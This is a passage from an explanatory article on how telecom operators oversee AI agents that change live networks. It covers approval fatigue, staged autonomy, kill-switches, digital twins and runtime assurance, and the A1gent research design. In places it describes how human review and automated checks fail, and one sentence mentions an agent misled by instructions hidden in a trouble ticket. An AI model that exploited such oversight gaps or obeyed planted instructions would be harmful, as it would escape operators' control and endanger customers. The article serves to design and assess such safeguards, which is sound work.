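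Deutsche Telekom has the most specific figures on speed. Its RAN Guardian agent, live in Germany since November 2025, looks for upcoming public events, checks whether nearby antennas can cope with the crowds, and changes settings if they can't. *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience with Agentic AI*, a company press release by Geelen, reports that the agent triggered over 100 corrective actions by itself at Christmas markets in its first month, and that it cut the time needed to manage a major event from hours to about a minute.

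A slow repair can also affect customers of another network. Johann Reindl and Guenter Klas, who led NGMN's project, pointed out in Fierce Network's *NGMN* that a call between two mobile networks depends on both. If one operator automates repairs and the other relies on engineers, the slower repair can limit the service both callers receive.

The number of changes can also make individual approval impractical. During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, T-Mobile's self-organising network made more than 30,000 antenna adjustments, according to EconoTimes' *AT&T, T-Mobile Expand AI Network Tasks*. Approving them at one minute each would have taken engineers more than 500 hours. The software was conventional automation, not a language model agent, but the example still rules out individual approval as a general rule for networks, because operators stopped requiring it for some kinds of change years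 ago.

Supporters of autonomy also point out that engineers have caused large outages with ordinary configuration changes that colleagues had reviewed. An agent is therefore an improvement if it causes less harm than engineers doing the same work, including the harm from leaving a fault unrepaired while they confer.

### The case for waiting

Jeremy Legg, AT&T's chief technology officer, told Reuters in October 2026 that full AI control of network operations was still years away because complex failures need human intervention. EconoTimes also reported his warning that the risks from third-party software and AI agents extend beyond AT&T's own systems. An operator can test its own agent thoroughly and still have little idea how a supplier's agent will respond to it.

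Legg was forecasting what AI can do, not stating a rule that engineers must approve every change. AT&T's practice comes closer to such a rule. In the company's own example, agents sort through a network incident and prepare a repair for an engineer to review. AT&T employees can also use an internal tool to build agents for customer operations, network engineering and support. Converge Digest reports that every workflow built with the tool includes mandatory human checkpoints. The first of these workflows in production updates customer service records, where an error is much easier to contain than one in a router.

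Deutsche Telekom also partly takes this position. It is extending its agents from the radio network to the rest of its operations while keeping human approval for critical changes, according to RCR Wireless News' *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (2026). A board member told TelecomTV that the company chose to keep a human in the loop to retain control. Yet the company's press release emphasises actions that RAN Guardian triggered autonomously.

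These statements are compatible if the agent makes routine adjustments alone and engineers approve only the critical ones. Alternatively, the board member may have used "in the loop" loosely to mean "on the loop". An operator comparing itself with Deutsche Telekom would need to know which explanation is correct.

BT's position is mixed too. In *Agents of change*, a TM Forum report (Bushaus and Taaffe, 2025), its network platform and security director, Nektaria Efthymiou, said BT had to put guardrails and security policies in place before using agents widely, because AI is no longer "sitting over the top of the network" but is moving into the heart of it. A colleague in BT's research group said the company was still working out how much autonomy to give each agent and whether another agent should supervise them. Reza Rahnama, who runs BT's mobile networks, was among the executives who voiced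 caution in Mobile World Live in April 2026. But he has also set out a vision of a "Dark NOC", according to TelcoTitans' *All AI/GenAI/ML (artificial intelligence, agentic, machine learning) articles*. The phrase usually means an operations centre that can run without staff.

Orange is cautious about the systems that agents depend on. Philippe Ensarguet, its vice-president of software engineering, told TM Forum that agents need good automation, which needs good data, which needs modern infrastructure. Only 15% to 20% of Orange's network functions were "cloud native" at the time, meaning they ran as modular software that Orange could update and restart through standard tools. An agent working on the rest would have to deal with older systems that may report less about their state and be harder to restore.

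The strongest reason to wait for an engineer's approval is that an agent's track record is least useful for predicting how it will handle rare failures. An agent may have fixed a thousand overloaded cells without ever having encountered a fault that cuts off the network's management connection along with its customer traffic. An engineer may not have seen one either, but can phone a colleague at the site, notice that an explanation makes no physical sense, or decide to leave the network alone until morning.

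### What happens to the person who supervises

Both arrangements rely on a person to oversee software that usually does the work correctly. Psychologists have studied this situation since long before language models, mainly in aviation.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid recommends, or to assume nothing is wrong if it raises no alarm, without checking other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* They gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always accurate. Half the students also had an automated aid that pointed out most events and recommended responses, and they knew it could be wrong.

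When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation 65% of the time, even though the gauges in front of them showed the correct information and they had learned to use it.

The 65% figure comes from students in a simple simulation, so it doesn't predict how engineers in an operations centre would perform. But the engineer's task is in some ways harder. The students could see directly from their gauges that the aid was wrong, while an engineer reviewing a plan to move traffic may have to search several systems to find the counter that contradicts it.

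Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993) studied how the pattern of automation failures affects people's attention. The 24 participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines, and they also had to catch any engine fault the automation missed. Participants whose automation stayed equally reliable throughout caught 33% of the faults it missed, compared with 82% for those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the missed faults.

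That last result matters for staffing, because an engineer who approves agents' plans between phone calls and other tickets is in the same position as the first group. An operator that wants approval to work may need to have someone do nothing else for part of a shift, which uses up some of the labour the agents were supposed to save.

Approval fatigue occurs when a person receives many requests, nearly all of them fine, and starts to approve them with less and less thought. Hospitals have a similar problem with warnings about drug prescriptions. In a review of earlier studies, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Many overrides were medically justified, which is partly why the habit forms.

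The queueing formula from the first section shows how even conscientious staff can become fatigued. Suppose agents submit 15 plans an hour, a proper review takes ten minutes, and two engineers are on duty. The load is ρ = 15 × (1/6) / 2 = 1.25, so the queue grows by three plans an hour and reaches 24 after an eight-hour shift. If the engineers cut each review to six minutes, the load falls to 0.75 and the queue disappears, but the log still has an engineer's name beside every change, just as it would with proper reviews.

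A better agent can make its reviewers less vigilant, because they come to trust it. Suppose an early version proposes a harmful change 5% of the time and its wary reviewers catch 90% of those, so 0.5% of all proposed changes are harmful and reach the network. A later version errs only 1% of the time, but its reviewers catch only 40% of the harmful changes, so 0.6% of all proposed changes are harmful and get through. Review still helps the later version, since 1% would get through without it. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an operator can't judge a supervised system by testing the agent alone.

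### The loss of practice

People who stop doing a task gradually lose the ability to do it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the rest to the operator, who then faces the hardest cases without the daily practice that would have prepared them.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested which skills fade. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. Their control of the aircraft and scanning of the instruments had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.

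The equivalent in a network would be an engineer who still knows the commands but is slow to work out which part of the network has failed. Level 4 would be difficult for that engineer, because the agents would handle the ordinary faults and pass on only the ones they could not fix, perhaps after hours of quiet and with several automatic changes already in place.

Engineers who approve every change may still get out of practice at diagnosing faults, because checking a diagnosis is easier than making one. This could happen under AT&T's arrangement, in which an engineer reviews a prepared repair. To keep engineers practised, operators could have them handle some ordinary faults without the agent's help or run regular drills, though either would reduce the speed they bought the agents for.

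Reindl and Klas acknowledged part of this when they told Fierce Network that designing, supervising and governing systems of many agents brings new challenges and will change job roles in operations, and that operators should start training people now. NGMN has not proposed an experiment to measure how well its members' engineers catch agents' mistakes, and cockpit studies can only partly substitute for one.

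### Can an engineer judge the plan in time?

In the first section's example, video calls keep freezing at an office. The supervising agent proposes to move the office's calls to a neighbouring cell and, at the same time, change how the core network routes the office's data. To judge this proposal, an engineer has to know whether the neighbouring cell has room, whether that cell's link to the data centre can carry the extra traffic, and whether the core change affects anyone else. Few engineers are expert in all three areas. A radio specialist might have good reason to approve the move to the neighbouring cell but have to take the core change on trust.

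For cross-domain changes, a review by two specialists would be sounder but slower, and it would bring back the coordination between teams that agents were meant to replace. A quick approval may be shallow, but a thorough one may take longer than the customer can wait. This tradeoff is the best argument for letting agents make such changes without approval.

The time available for review varies a great deal, though, and judging by Deutsche Telekom's figures, engineers often have more of it than talk of machine speed implies. A hundred actions in a month is three or four a day across Germany. During the carnival season in February 2026, RAN Guardian identified about 130 events that each expected more than 10,000 people. Geelen reports that the 611 mobile sites serving them were all checked in advance and that only five reached peak load and needed adjusting during the event, few enough for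 an engineer to have reviewed each adjustment.

The argument for letting the agent act alone there is that it saves time, but this doesn't settle the question. Geelen's earlier announcement of the launch gave a more modest saving, from roughly an hour to a few minutes. If a job that took an hour now takes the agent one minute, and an engineer then spends five minutes on review, the total is still 90% shorter. Most of the benefit comes from faster detection and diagnosis, which an operator can have without giving up approval. The five minutes of review may matter when a crowd has already overloaded a cell, but not when the agent spots a problem the day before a parade.

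Engineers also need more than a list of commands to review a plan, because the list shows what will change but not whether the diagnosis behind it is right. Ericsson wants agents to state why they propose an action and what outcome they expect, so that someone or something else can check the action before it goes ahead. The expected outcome is especially useful because engineers can compare it with what happens. If the agent predicts that dropped calls will fall by half within ten minutes and they don't, the engineer knows to reverse the change without following the model's reasoning. But a fluent explanation can make automation bias worse by giving a tired reviewer another reason to agree.

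### What engineers would use to intervene

The gap NGMN found in standards for escalations and overrides is a problem for both sides, because one relies on engineers to approve changes and the other relies on them to handle exceptions. NGMN says that many of the interfaces people would need, mostly management dashboards, do not exist today.

An escalation has to include the agent's actions as well as the original fault. If an agent has already moved traffic and restarted a router before asking for help, an engineer who sees only the first alarm will diagnose the network as it was before those changes. Agents from three suppliers might present this history in three formats, on three screens.

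Overriding an agent also takes more than pressing "reject". If an engineer restores a cell's old power setting, an energy-saving agent may lower it again a minute later because it received no signal that a person had taken over. The engineer needs a way to lock the setting against every agent that can change it. Stopping an agent halfway through a plan can be worse than letting it finish if it has removed a route but not yet added the replacement.

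NGMN wants operators to have kill-switches that shut agents down in an orderly way, protecting the live network and saving the agents' logs. Engineers could trigger the switch, as could software when performance falls below a threshold or an agent behaves strangely. No common standard yet defines an orderly shutdown for agents from several suppliers that are partway through a joint repair.

Once approval has become routine, an engineer's signature on each change may add little protection, but people still control the agent in other ways. They choose which tools it can reach, write its policy, limit how many sites it can change at once, and can revoke its access. They make these decisions rarely enough to think each one through. However, they make them in advance and can't foresee every situation, so a mistake in one will affect every change the agent makes under it.

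An operator can test whether its engineers catch errors in the changes they review. In airport security, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images, and managers record how many the staff notice. An operator could similarly give reviewers harmless test plans that contain a known error, and block those plans from the live network even if an engineer approves them. The share of errors caught would help management judge how much protection the reviews provide.

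### Approval only above a risk threshold

The usual answer to approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. In Deutsche Telekom's interview *How much should an AI agent be allowed to decide on its own?* (2026), Sven Giesselbach of its subsidiary T-Systems argues for matching the control to each action instead of applying the maximum everywhere. The T-AI Agentic Hub, a platform the company sells to other businesses, rates each action by risk and determines when a person has to step in. Customers can require approval every time for particularly critical actions. The interview promotes that product and doesn't describe how Deutsche Telekom runs its own network.

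The risk assessment in NGMN's fault workflow applies the same principle to networks. If agents make 1,000 changes a month and engineers spend 20 minutes reviewing each, review takes 333 hours. If only 50 changes exceed the risk threshold and need review, it takes about 17 hours, so engineers can spend longer on each of them.

The risk rating is safer if it is based on facts from outside the language model that planned the change. If the same model also rates the risk, and its plan fails to account for a hospital in the coverage area, its risk estimate will too, and the change will pass as routine. The rating could instead be based on how many cells are affected, whether the users include emergency services, and whether a rollback would restore service or only the settings.

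Small changes can also add up. Lowering one cell's power slightly is harmless if its neighbours cover the edges. But if forty agents each do the same in adjoining cells, gaps could open between all the cells, even though no single decision came near the threshold. The operator therefore has to set limits on each action and on the total change in an area over a period.

Operators will face pressure to require approval for fewer changes over time, because unnecessary approvals look like waste and prevented outages do not appear in the accounts. According to RCR Wireless News, Deutsche Telekom's rule applies to critical changes. A company could keep the wording of that rule while gradually removing actions from the critical list. Auditors would need to compare the lists from year to year to see how much authority the agents have gained.

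### Autonomy earned in stages

Another answer is that agents aren't ready to act alone, and that operators need a way to tell when they are. Ensarguet of Orange described four stages in RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), and said operators have to earn trust and prove business value at each one. The table applies the stages to the freezing video calls.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the engineer does |
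|---|---|---|
| Assist | Collects alarms and counters from the cells near the office | Finds the fault and repairs it |
| Recommend | Proposes moving the calls to a neighbouring cell | Accepts or rejects the proposal |
| Act within boundaries | Moves the calls if the neighbouring cell has enough spare capacity | Handles cases outside the boundaries |
| Orchestrate | Directs a joint repair by radio, transport and core agents | Sets goals and takes escalations |

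The two camps disagree mainly about when to go from the second stage to the third. NGMN suggests first running a system capable of Level 4 under supervision, in effect at Level 3, or letting it act on a small part of the network. Agents would be scored on measures such as the accuracy of their decisions and the success of their changes. They would gain responsibility if they did well and lose it if their scores fell.

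Because of automation bias, the share of proposals that engineers accept is an unreliable measure of the agent at the second stage. If engineers go along with many wrong recommendations, a 98% acceptance rate partly reflects their habit of agreeing, and the operator would promote the agent because of the same uncritical acceptance that approval was supposed to prevent. A better test is to have engineers diagnose a sample of faults without seeing the agent's answers, then compare their diagnoses with the agent's and check both against what eventually fixed each fault.

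Judging an agent's failure rate also takes enough trials. If an agent completes n independent actions without a harmful one, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 actions with no harmful ones. RAN Guardian took just over 100 actions in its first month, and the company hasn't reported how many of them helped. Even if none had been harmful, the failure rate could still have been as high as about 3%, which no operator would accept across a whole network.

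The formula also assumes that future work resembles past work. An agent's success at Christmas markets is evidence of how it will handle next year's, but much weaker evidence of how it will handle a flood or a failed core database. Engineers would have to establish trust separately for each kind of task, and rare tasks may never provide 3,000 trials. Tests in a digital twin can add trials if the twin behaves like the real network under the relevant conditions.

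Evidence from earlier trials also weakens each time an agent changes. NGMN warns that an agent that passed certification might fail it after learning from its work, and the same is true when a supplier replaces the underlying language model. If an operator updates its agents every few months but needs a year of live work to reach 3,000 actions on some task, part of that record will always come from earlier versions.

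The hardest part of the scheme for operators may be taking responsibility away from an agent. If an agent's score falls after an update, its work goes back to the engineers, possibly in the middle of an incident. By then they may not have done that work for two years, and the operator may have cut the team. Any operator that plans to give agents responsibility in stages has to keep enough practised engineers on each shift to take the work back.

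## Letting models plan while conventional software acts

A third position in the debate is that agents should never control equipment directly, because work is then easier to take back from them. A language model interprets the operator's goal and proposes an action, and conventional software checks the action against fixed rules and carries it out if it passes. Engineers may still approve some changes, but safety no longer depends mainly on a busy person spotting a mistake.

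In their survey *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), from Nokia Bell Labs and several universities, state this position in general terms. They call the model's output a "proposal artifact", meaning anything a person or program can inspect before it takes effect, such as a diagnosis, a draft configuration or a rollout plan. They would keep "commit authority", the power to approve a proposal for the live network, outside the model. They conclude that the evidence does not yet support giving agents direct, end-to-end authority over live networks.

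Unlike an agent that acts within policy, the model in this third arrangement cannot issue commands, so if it ignores its instructions, the result is only a bad proposal.

### How A1gent turns a goal into a policy

*Agentic Open RAN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to a simulated radio network in a system called A1gent. An rApp in the slow controller uses a language model to turn the operator's goal into A1 policies. Three xApps in the fast controller work under those policies. One hands phones with poor service to a better cell, another shifts load from busy cells to quiet ones, and the third puts idle cells to sleep. The first two act on base stations through E2, while sleep and wake requests go through the SMO and O1.

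Each policy is "typed", meaning it is a form with fixed fields that each accept one kind of value. An xApp registers the form it accepts, and the rApp fills in the values. The model can't request a router restart from the load xApp, because the form has no field for that.

Suppose an operator asks A1gent to protect one user and keep every cell below 85% of its resource blocks. The request goes through four steps:

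1. The rApp chooses a general strategy (service first, load first or energy first) based on the phase of the incident and some coarse measurements.
2. The model turns the goal into numbers that lie between a cautious preset and an aggressive one.
3. Ordinary code forces each number into its permitted range, limits how fast it can change, checks the form and publishes it with a version number. If the model answers too late or returns something invalid, a simple formula supplies the values.
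4. Once a second, the xApps compare measurements with the policy and propose actions. The rApp merges the proposals and sends out those that pass its checks.

Li and colleagues give two examples of the arithmetic in the second step:

offset step (dB) = 0.5 + w₁ × (1.5 − 0.5)

download target (Mbps) = 0.3 + w₂ × (0.8 − 0.3)

The offset is a bias that makes phones switch to a neighbouring cell earlier or later. The weights w₁ and w₂ represent how much the operator cares about load and service quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. If w₁ is 0.6, the step is 1.1 dB. The step stays between 0.5 and 1.5 dB whatever weight the model picks on that scale.

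The policies have 17 fields in total, and different components control them.

| Component | What it may change | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model in the rApp | Four targets drawn from the operator's goal, such as the load at which a cell counts as busy | Permitted ranges |
| Adaptive tuner, which also uses the model | Twelve thresholds, timers and step sizes, every 30 to 60 seconds | Permitted ranges, a maximum step and a waiting time for each field |
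| Platform software, without the model | One ceiling on uplink interference | Its own settings |
| xApps | Nothing directly; they propose handovers, offsets, sleep and wake | The merger and its checks |
| Merger and dispatcher | Which proposals go out | A fixed order of priority and the hard limits |

The hard limits are outside the policies, where neither the model nor the tuner can edit them. They include a range of −6 to +6 dB for the total offset, a minimum number of active cells, and waiting times between changes. The tuner adjusts softer values, such as the definition of "idle". If a cell keeps waking shortly after going to sleep, the tuner makes that definition stricter and logs the old value, the new value and the reason.

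When proposals compete, the merger removes duplicates and ranks energy first, then service quality, then load. This fixed order makes decisions easy to replay and audit, but it may not suit every situation. If the energy xApp proposes putting a cell to sleep just as the service xApp proposes moving a phone with poor service there, the sleep request ranks higher. In an emergency, most operators would want the service request to rank higher, so A1gent has to block the sleep request through other settings, such as stricter idle thresholds and the minimum number of active cells.

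Planning and acting are also less separate than they appear in the design, because the xApps query the language model too. The model has a small role in handovers, where it can suggest a destination after software determines that a phone needs to move. But the energy xApp proposes putting a cell to sleep if the cell passes the idle test *or* the model recommends it, so the model's answer alone can trigger a proposal to shut down a cell that is still carrying traffic. The later checks might not stop this, because they cover waiting times and the number of active cells. Replacing "or" with "and" would let the model block a sleep request but not start one.

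The xApps don't wait for a late answer from the model, which protects the control loop from delays. But identical measurements can then lead to different actions, depending on whether the answer arrived in time. Li and colleagues' description of the fast loop as deterministic therefore fits the limits and the merger better than it fits the xApps.

### What the simulation measured

Li and colleagues compared A1gent, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an ordinary handover rule that moves a phone to a neighbouring cell when that cell's signal is sufficiently better. The test network had nine cells and 20 phones, and the test covered the normal, emergency and recovery phases of a traffic surge.

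| Measure | Ordinary handover | A1gent |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency: download speed at the 10th percentile | 0.280 Mbps | 0.336 Mbps |
| Emergency: download speed at the 90th percentile | 2.230 Mbps | 1.080 Mbps |
| Samples below 0.1 Mbps in the first 300 seconds | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| Recovery: download speed at the 20th percentile | 0.298 Mbps | 0.370 Mbps |
| Recovery: incident area's share of download traffic | 17% | 44% |

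The slowest phones' speeds rose 20% in the emergency, as the operator intended, while the fastest phones lost about half their speed. The ratio between the two percentiles fell from 8.0 to 3.2, mostly because the fastest phones slowed down. The slow phones' gain alone would have reduced it only to 6.6. Li and colleagues describe this as a deliberate trade-off for fairness.

The comparison doesn't show how much the language model contributed, because the ordinary handover rule had no xApps. The same three xApps with well-chosen fixed policies might have done as well. The network stayed within its limits throughout, but the clamps enforce those limits by design. A harder test of safety would count how often the model proposed actions outside the limits, and how often it proposed actions within them that made service worse.

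### One change, check by check

A1gent mostly covers limits and merging. The NGMN Alliance lists a longer series of safeguards for agents in live networks. The earlier request to cut power use in a business district overnight but keep the hospital covered shows how they would work together. The agent proposes switching off the second carrier at 12 cells from midnight to 5 a.m.

The agent first has to prove who it is and what it may do. NGMN wants every agent to have a stable identity, a narrow role, and access that begins when a task starts and expires on a timer. The agent must break the operator's goal into specific technical actions and show that it has permission for each. This check stops an impostor or an agent that tries to act in another district, but not an authorised agent that has a bad plan or has been misled by instructions hidden in a trouble ticket. The timer also creates a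 risk, because the agent may be unable to switch the carriers back on if its access expires at exactly five.

NGMN places a policy engine between two filters. The input filter examines the request, and the policy engine applies the operator's rules. The output filter then inspects the final commands, because a model can generate a faulty command even after a sensible decision. A rule might allow at most 15 cells in one change and forbid switching off a cell's last carrier. Such rules catch malformed commands, extreme values and changes that are too broad, but they miss an acceptable value applied to the wrong cell, such as a hospital's cell that nobody has marked as protected.

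The operator then tries the change in a digital twin, which estimates how traffic would move to the remaining carriers. The twin can reveal a problem that no single limit covers, such as an overload at cells beside a railway station when the last trains arrive. It can't predict the effect of something it doesn't contain, like a new building or a bug in a supplier's latest software.

Outshift, a unit of the network equipment maker Cisco, describes a demonstration of this kind of check with Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecom provider. A subtle configuration error had passed Swisscom's usual tests and caused a major outage. The companies then built a pipeline in which several agents use a digital twin to simulate and check each change before deployment. Cisco says the pipeline took four months to build and then reproduced and prevented the exact outage.

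"Prevented" here means that the pipeline would have blocked a change that had already caused an outage. The developers also knew which error they were looking for. Replaying a past outage is a sensible first test, but to learn how much protection the pipeline gives, Swisscom would need to know how many unfamiliar errors it catches and how many harmless changes it blocks. The agents in this design check changes instead of proposing them, so their mistakes lead to missed faults or false alarms but do not directly alter the network.

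If the twin shows no problem, the operator switches off the carrier at two of the 12 cells for one night. This trial reveals effects that the twin mispredicted while exposing few customers to them. But it can miss effects that appear only at full scale. During the trial, neighbouring cells can absorb the displaced traffic because they still have both carriers, but that spare capacity is gone when all 12 cells lose one. Results from a quiet Tuesday are also weak evidence of what will happen on a busier Friday.

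Throughout the change, monitoring software compares the network's performance with what the agent predicted. NGMN wants it to watch the agent too, and to contain the agent automatically if its behaviour becomes abnormal. Monitoring catches a rise in dropped calls or a sudden burst of commands. It is less effective at detecting a complete loss of coverage, because a phone that can't reach any cell can't report the problem at the time.

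Harm can also appear late, after other changes have made its cause unclear. *Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ledger for this. The system counts a change as successful only after the predicted effect has appeared over a set period, and it links any delayed damage to the change responsible.

If the measurements worsen, the software rolls the change back. This works when monitoring has detected the harm and restoring the old settings stops it. Rollback can fail if other parts of the network have changed in the meantime. For example, another application may have raised the power of neighbouring cells to fill a coverage gap, so that switching the carriers back on causes interference.

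Operators use the kill-switch described earlier for an orderly shutdown when the agent itself is the problem, including in a security breach. Stopping the agent prevents it from repeating a harmful change but does not reverse the changes it has already made. If the operator stops this agent at two o'clock, 12 carriers remain off, and there may be nothing scheduled to turn them back on at five. Conventional software should therefore store the wake-up time from the start.

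A1gent's xApps continue under their last policy when the rApp sends nothing new. This keeps the cells under control if the rApp is shut down, but it also keeps a bad policy in force. An expiry time on each policy, after which the xApps return to safe defaults, would limit the damage. A1gent allows for expiry times on the tuner's changes.

### Approvals that expire

The network keeps changing while these checks run. In September 2026, Belter and Głąbowski argued in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* that autonomous networks lack a layer to deal with this. They point out that a digital twin can predict what an action will do, but that prediction doesn't determine whether the action should go ahead under current conditions.

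Their answer is runtime assurance, which means checking decisions continuously while a system operates. The idea comes from safety-critical engineering. In the older Simplex architecture, an advanced controller runs a machine until its behaviour becomes unsafe, and then a simpler controller takes over. Belter and Głąbowski would put an assurance layer between all of a network's control software and its equipment. They write each decision as

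d = (a, α, δ)

where a is the action, α is the set of assumptions behind it, and δ is the set of things it depends on, such as shared equipment or another controller's behaviour. The decision is valid at time t if

Valid(d, t) = State(t) ⊨ α ∧ Dependencies(t) ≈ δ

The network's current state must satisfy the assumptions, and the dependencies must still be within acceptable limits. A decision that was valid when the agent made it can become invalid a minute later, even if no one made a mistake.

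Their example is also a carrier shutdown. An energy controller decides to switch a carrier off while traffic is low, and the layer approves. Before the command is sent, a second controller predicts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity, so the approval lapses. The layer can accept, modify, delay or reject an action, or roll back one that has already happened. Here it modifies the action, lowering the carrier's power instead of switching it off. This saves some energy and keeps the carrier available.

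A language model can't reliably list its own assumptions, so the layer has to collect them in other ways. It can apply the operator's rules, record the state of the network when the model made its decision, estimate which inputs influenced the result, and learn from how similar decisions turned out. Belter and Głąbowski suggest that if this information is incomplete, the approval could last only while the recorded conditions stay the same. Taken literally, this would cancel almost every approval, because traffic changes constantly. An operator would have to choose tolerances, and a wide tolerance would let some outdated decisions through.

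The checks also have to fit into the time available:

T(decision) + T(assurance) + T(enforcement) ≤ T(control)

A one-second control loop leaves 0.18 seconds for assurance if the model takes 0.8 seconds and delivering the command takes 0.02. Comparing every pair of N controllers takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 780 for 40 controllers. Belter and Głąbowski would compare only controllers that share resources and run deeper analysis in the background. If time runs out during a conflict, the assurance layer would reject the lower-priority action.

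Calling this layer "missing" is a slight exaggeration, because A1gent already repeats some of its checks every second and He and colleagues' system does something similar. But each design covers only its own components, whereas Belter and Głąbowski want a layer that works across controllers from different suppliers. They have not yet tested theirs, so nobody knows whether it would be fast enough.

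The O-RAN ALLIANCE has worked on the related problem of how a radio network survives a failure. Its *76 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2025* lists the first version of a technical report, *O-RAN Resiliency*, which studies failure scenarios and possible solutions and identifies which interfaces and components they might affect. The report is non-binding, and the alliance's summary does not mention checking an agent's decisions. Resilience would still matter to an operator that uses agents, because it limits the damage when every check has missed an error.

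### Where the safeguards can fail

Several of these safeguards rely on a digital twin that matches the real network. Zhang and colleagues warn that a twin that no longer matches the network can give operators false confidence. Software can measure the mismatch, according to He and colleagues. When the twin's predictions differ too much from live measurements, their system stops using the twin, makes smaller changes and applies stricter limits until the two agree again.

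They also simulated the system without the twin. Removing it did moderate harm on average but more in rare situations such as a sudden crowd. This complicates their reply, because a sudden crowd is also likely to make the twin out of date, so the system may have to stop using the twin when it would help most.

Their other main protection is a gate that lets a change proceed only if six values are within limits: the predicted risk of breaking a service guarantee, the uncertainty, the resources used, the consistency of the explanation, the number of cells affected, and the recent rate of changes. Otherwise the system takes a smaller step, waits or rolls back. When they removed parts of the system one at a time, removing the gate had the largest effect on energy use, control traffic and the number of actions. Without it, large changes had side effects that later changes had to correct.

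The simulation had 12 cells, 20 phones and no buildings to block signals. Results for each measure are scaled from the best version to the worst, so they show which version did worse but not by how much. I take them as support for limiting the size and rate of changes, not as an estimate of how much harm a gate would prevent in a city.

A more basic objection is that a permitted action can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark, IntentOpt, which tests whether models can turn a request into a mathematical problem for conventional software to solve. A good answer has to run, have a feasible solution and match what the person asked for. Conventional software can check the first two. The benchmark checks the third using a right answer its designers already know, which isn't available in a live network.

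An operator could keep a list of hospitals and emergency call centres and have ordinary code protect them in every policy, regardless of what the model wrote. This works for priorities the operator knows in advance, but not for a request to keep tomorrow's marathon route covered, because the model has to work out which cells the request refers to. Limiting the size of the change and trying it on a few cells first would then reduce the harm from a misreading, but wouldn't prevent the misreading itself.

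Because some changes can't be undone, Belter and Głąbowski would have the layer classify how reversible each action is before it begins. If moving a running service to another data centre has no simple reversal, the layer would need a prepared plan to compensate for a failed move, or it would reject the move if it was too risky. An operator could also require human approval for such actions. These safeguards depend on correct classification, and an action that is normally reversible may stop being so during an outage.

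Rollback only works if the old settings can reach the equipment. If a change cuts the management link, the controller can't send them, and engineers may be locked out too, as happened when Rogers lost its management network in Canada in 2022. The best solution is to store the old settings on the device itself, so that it can restore them without a connection. NETCONF's provisional changes, described in the first section, work this way. The method fails if the router has crashed or doesn't support the feature. Even when it works, the disruption lasts until the provisional change times out, and routers that revert at different moments may pass through combinations of old and new settings that nobody has tested.

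The safeguards also make agents less useful. A1gent can adjust only 17 fields, which makes it fairly easy to check but unable to repair a broken transport link. NGMN's plan for agents to call existing automation as a tool is a compromise, since the operator can add abilities one tested tool at a time. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that a sequence of steps that is safe in one part of the network may have unsafe effects on other parts.

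He and colleagues offer some evidence that the division can preserve much of the benefit. They left the fast controllers unchanged and added a language model to the slow one, where it adjusted the budgets of three network slices about once a minute. Resource use fell by 7% to 10%, and decisions about admitting slices became four to seven percentage points more accurate. Software checked every budget before it took effect and replaced invalid ones with cautious defaults. These results also come from their simulation.

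There is much less evidence from live networks. Among the systems Zhang and colleagues reviewed, assistants and workflow agents have the strongest production records. BiAn helps engineers locate failures in Alibaba Cloud's network, and Confucius, which checks a workflow before it changes anything, has run for two years with more than 60 applications. Systems in which a language model writes goals for a conventional controller, the arrangement closest to A1gent, are still mostly confined to prototypes and benchmarks. The case for them therefore rests more on sound engineering principles than on experience in phone networks.

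Five questions bear on whether agents should act within policy, wait for an engineer's approval, or have conventional software carry out their plans. The most basic is how accurate agents are, since an agent that rarely makes mistakes needs less checking. Another is how far an error spreads before a person or a program can stop it. All three approaches also have to account for falsified data, because an agent, an engineer and a policy engine may all rely on the same measurements. The fourth question is whether a fixed rule, a negotiation or a person settles conflicts between agents' goals. The last is what the law requires of the operator if a change cuts off emergency calls, and whether an engineer's approval or a log of automated checks affects the operator's responsibility.

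## How often agents get network tasks wrong

An agent's accuracy depends on the task. Researchers test four kinds of network task: answering telecom questions, finding the cause of a fault, writing a configuration, and changing a running network. They have published many results on answering questions but very few on changing a running network, which is the only one of these tasks that can cut off a customer.

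### Answering telecom questions

When GSMA launched its Open-Telco benchmarks in February 2025, it reported that GPT-4 scored below 75% on TeleQnA, a set of questions about telecom research and standards, and below 40% on classifying 3GPP documents. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so those scores are mainly of historical interest. *OTel* (Tavakkoli, Diamos and colleagues, 2026) reports that GSMA's leaderboard now combines tests of telecom knowledge, O-RAN specifications, 5G source code, 3GPP documents, technical tables, mathematics and fault diagnosis.

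Models specialised for telecoms lead the leaderboard. In *TelecomGPT-R1*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (September 2026) reported that their model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 89.64% on seven leaderboard tests, ahead of the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models listed there. GSMA Intelligence's *AT&T charts a new course with OTel 2.0* notes that the top three models are all adapted to telecoms.

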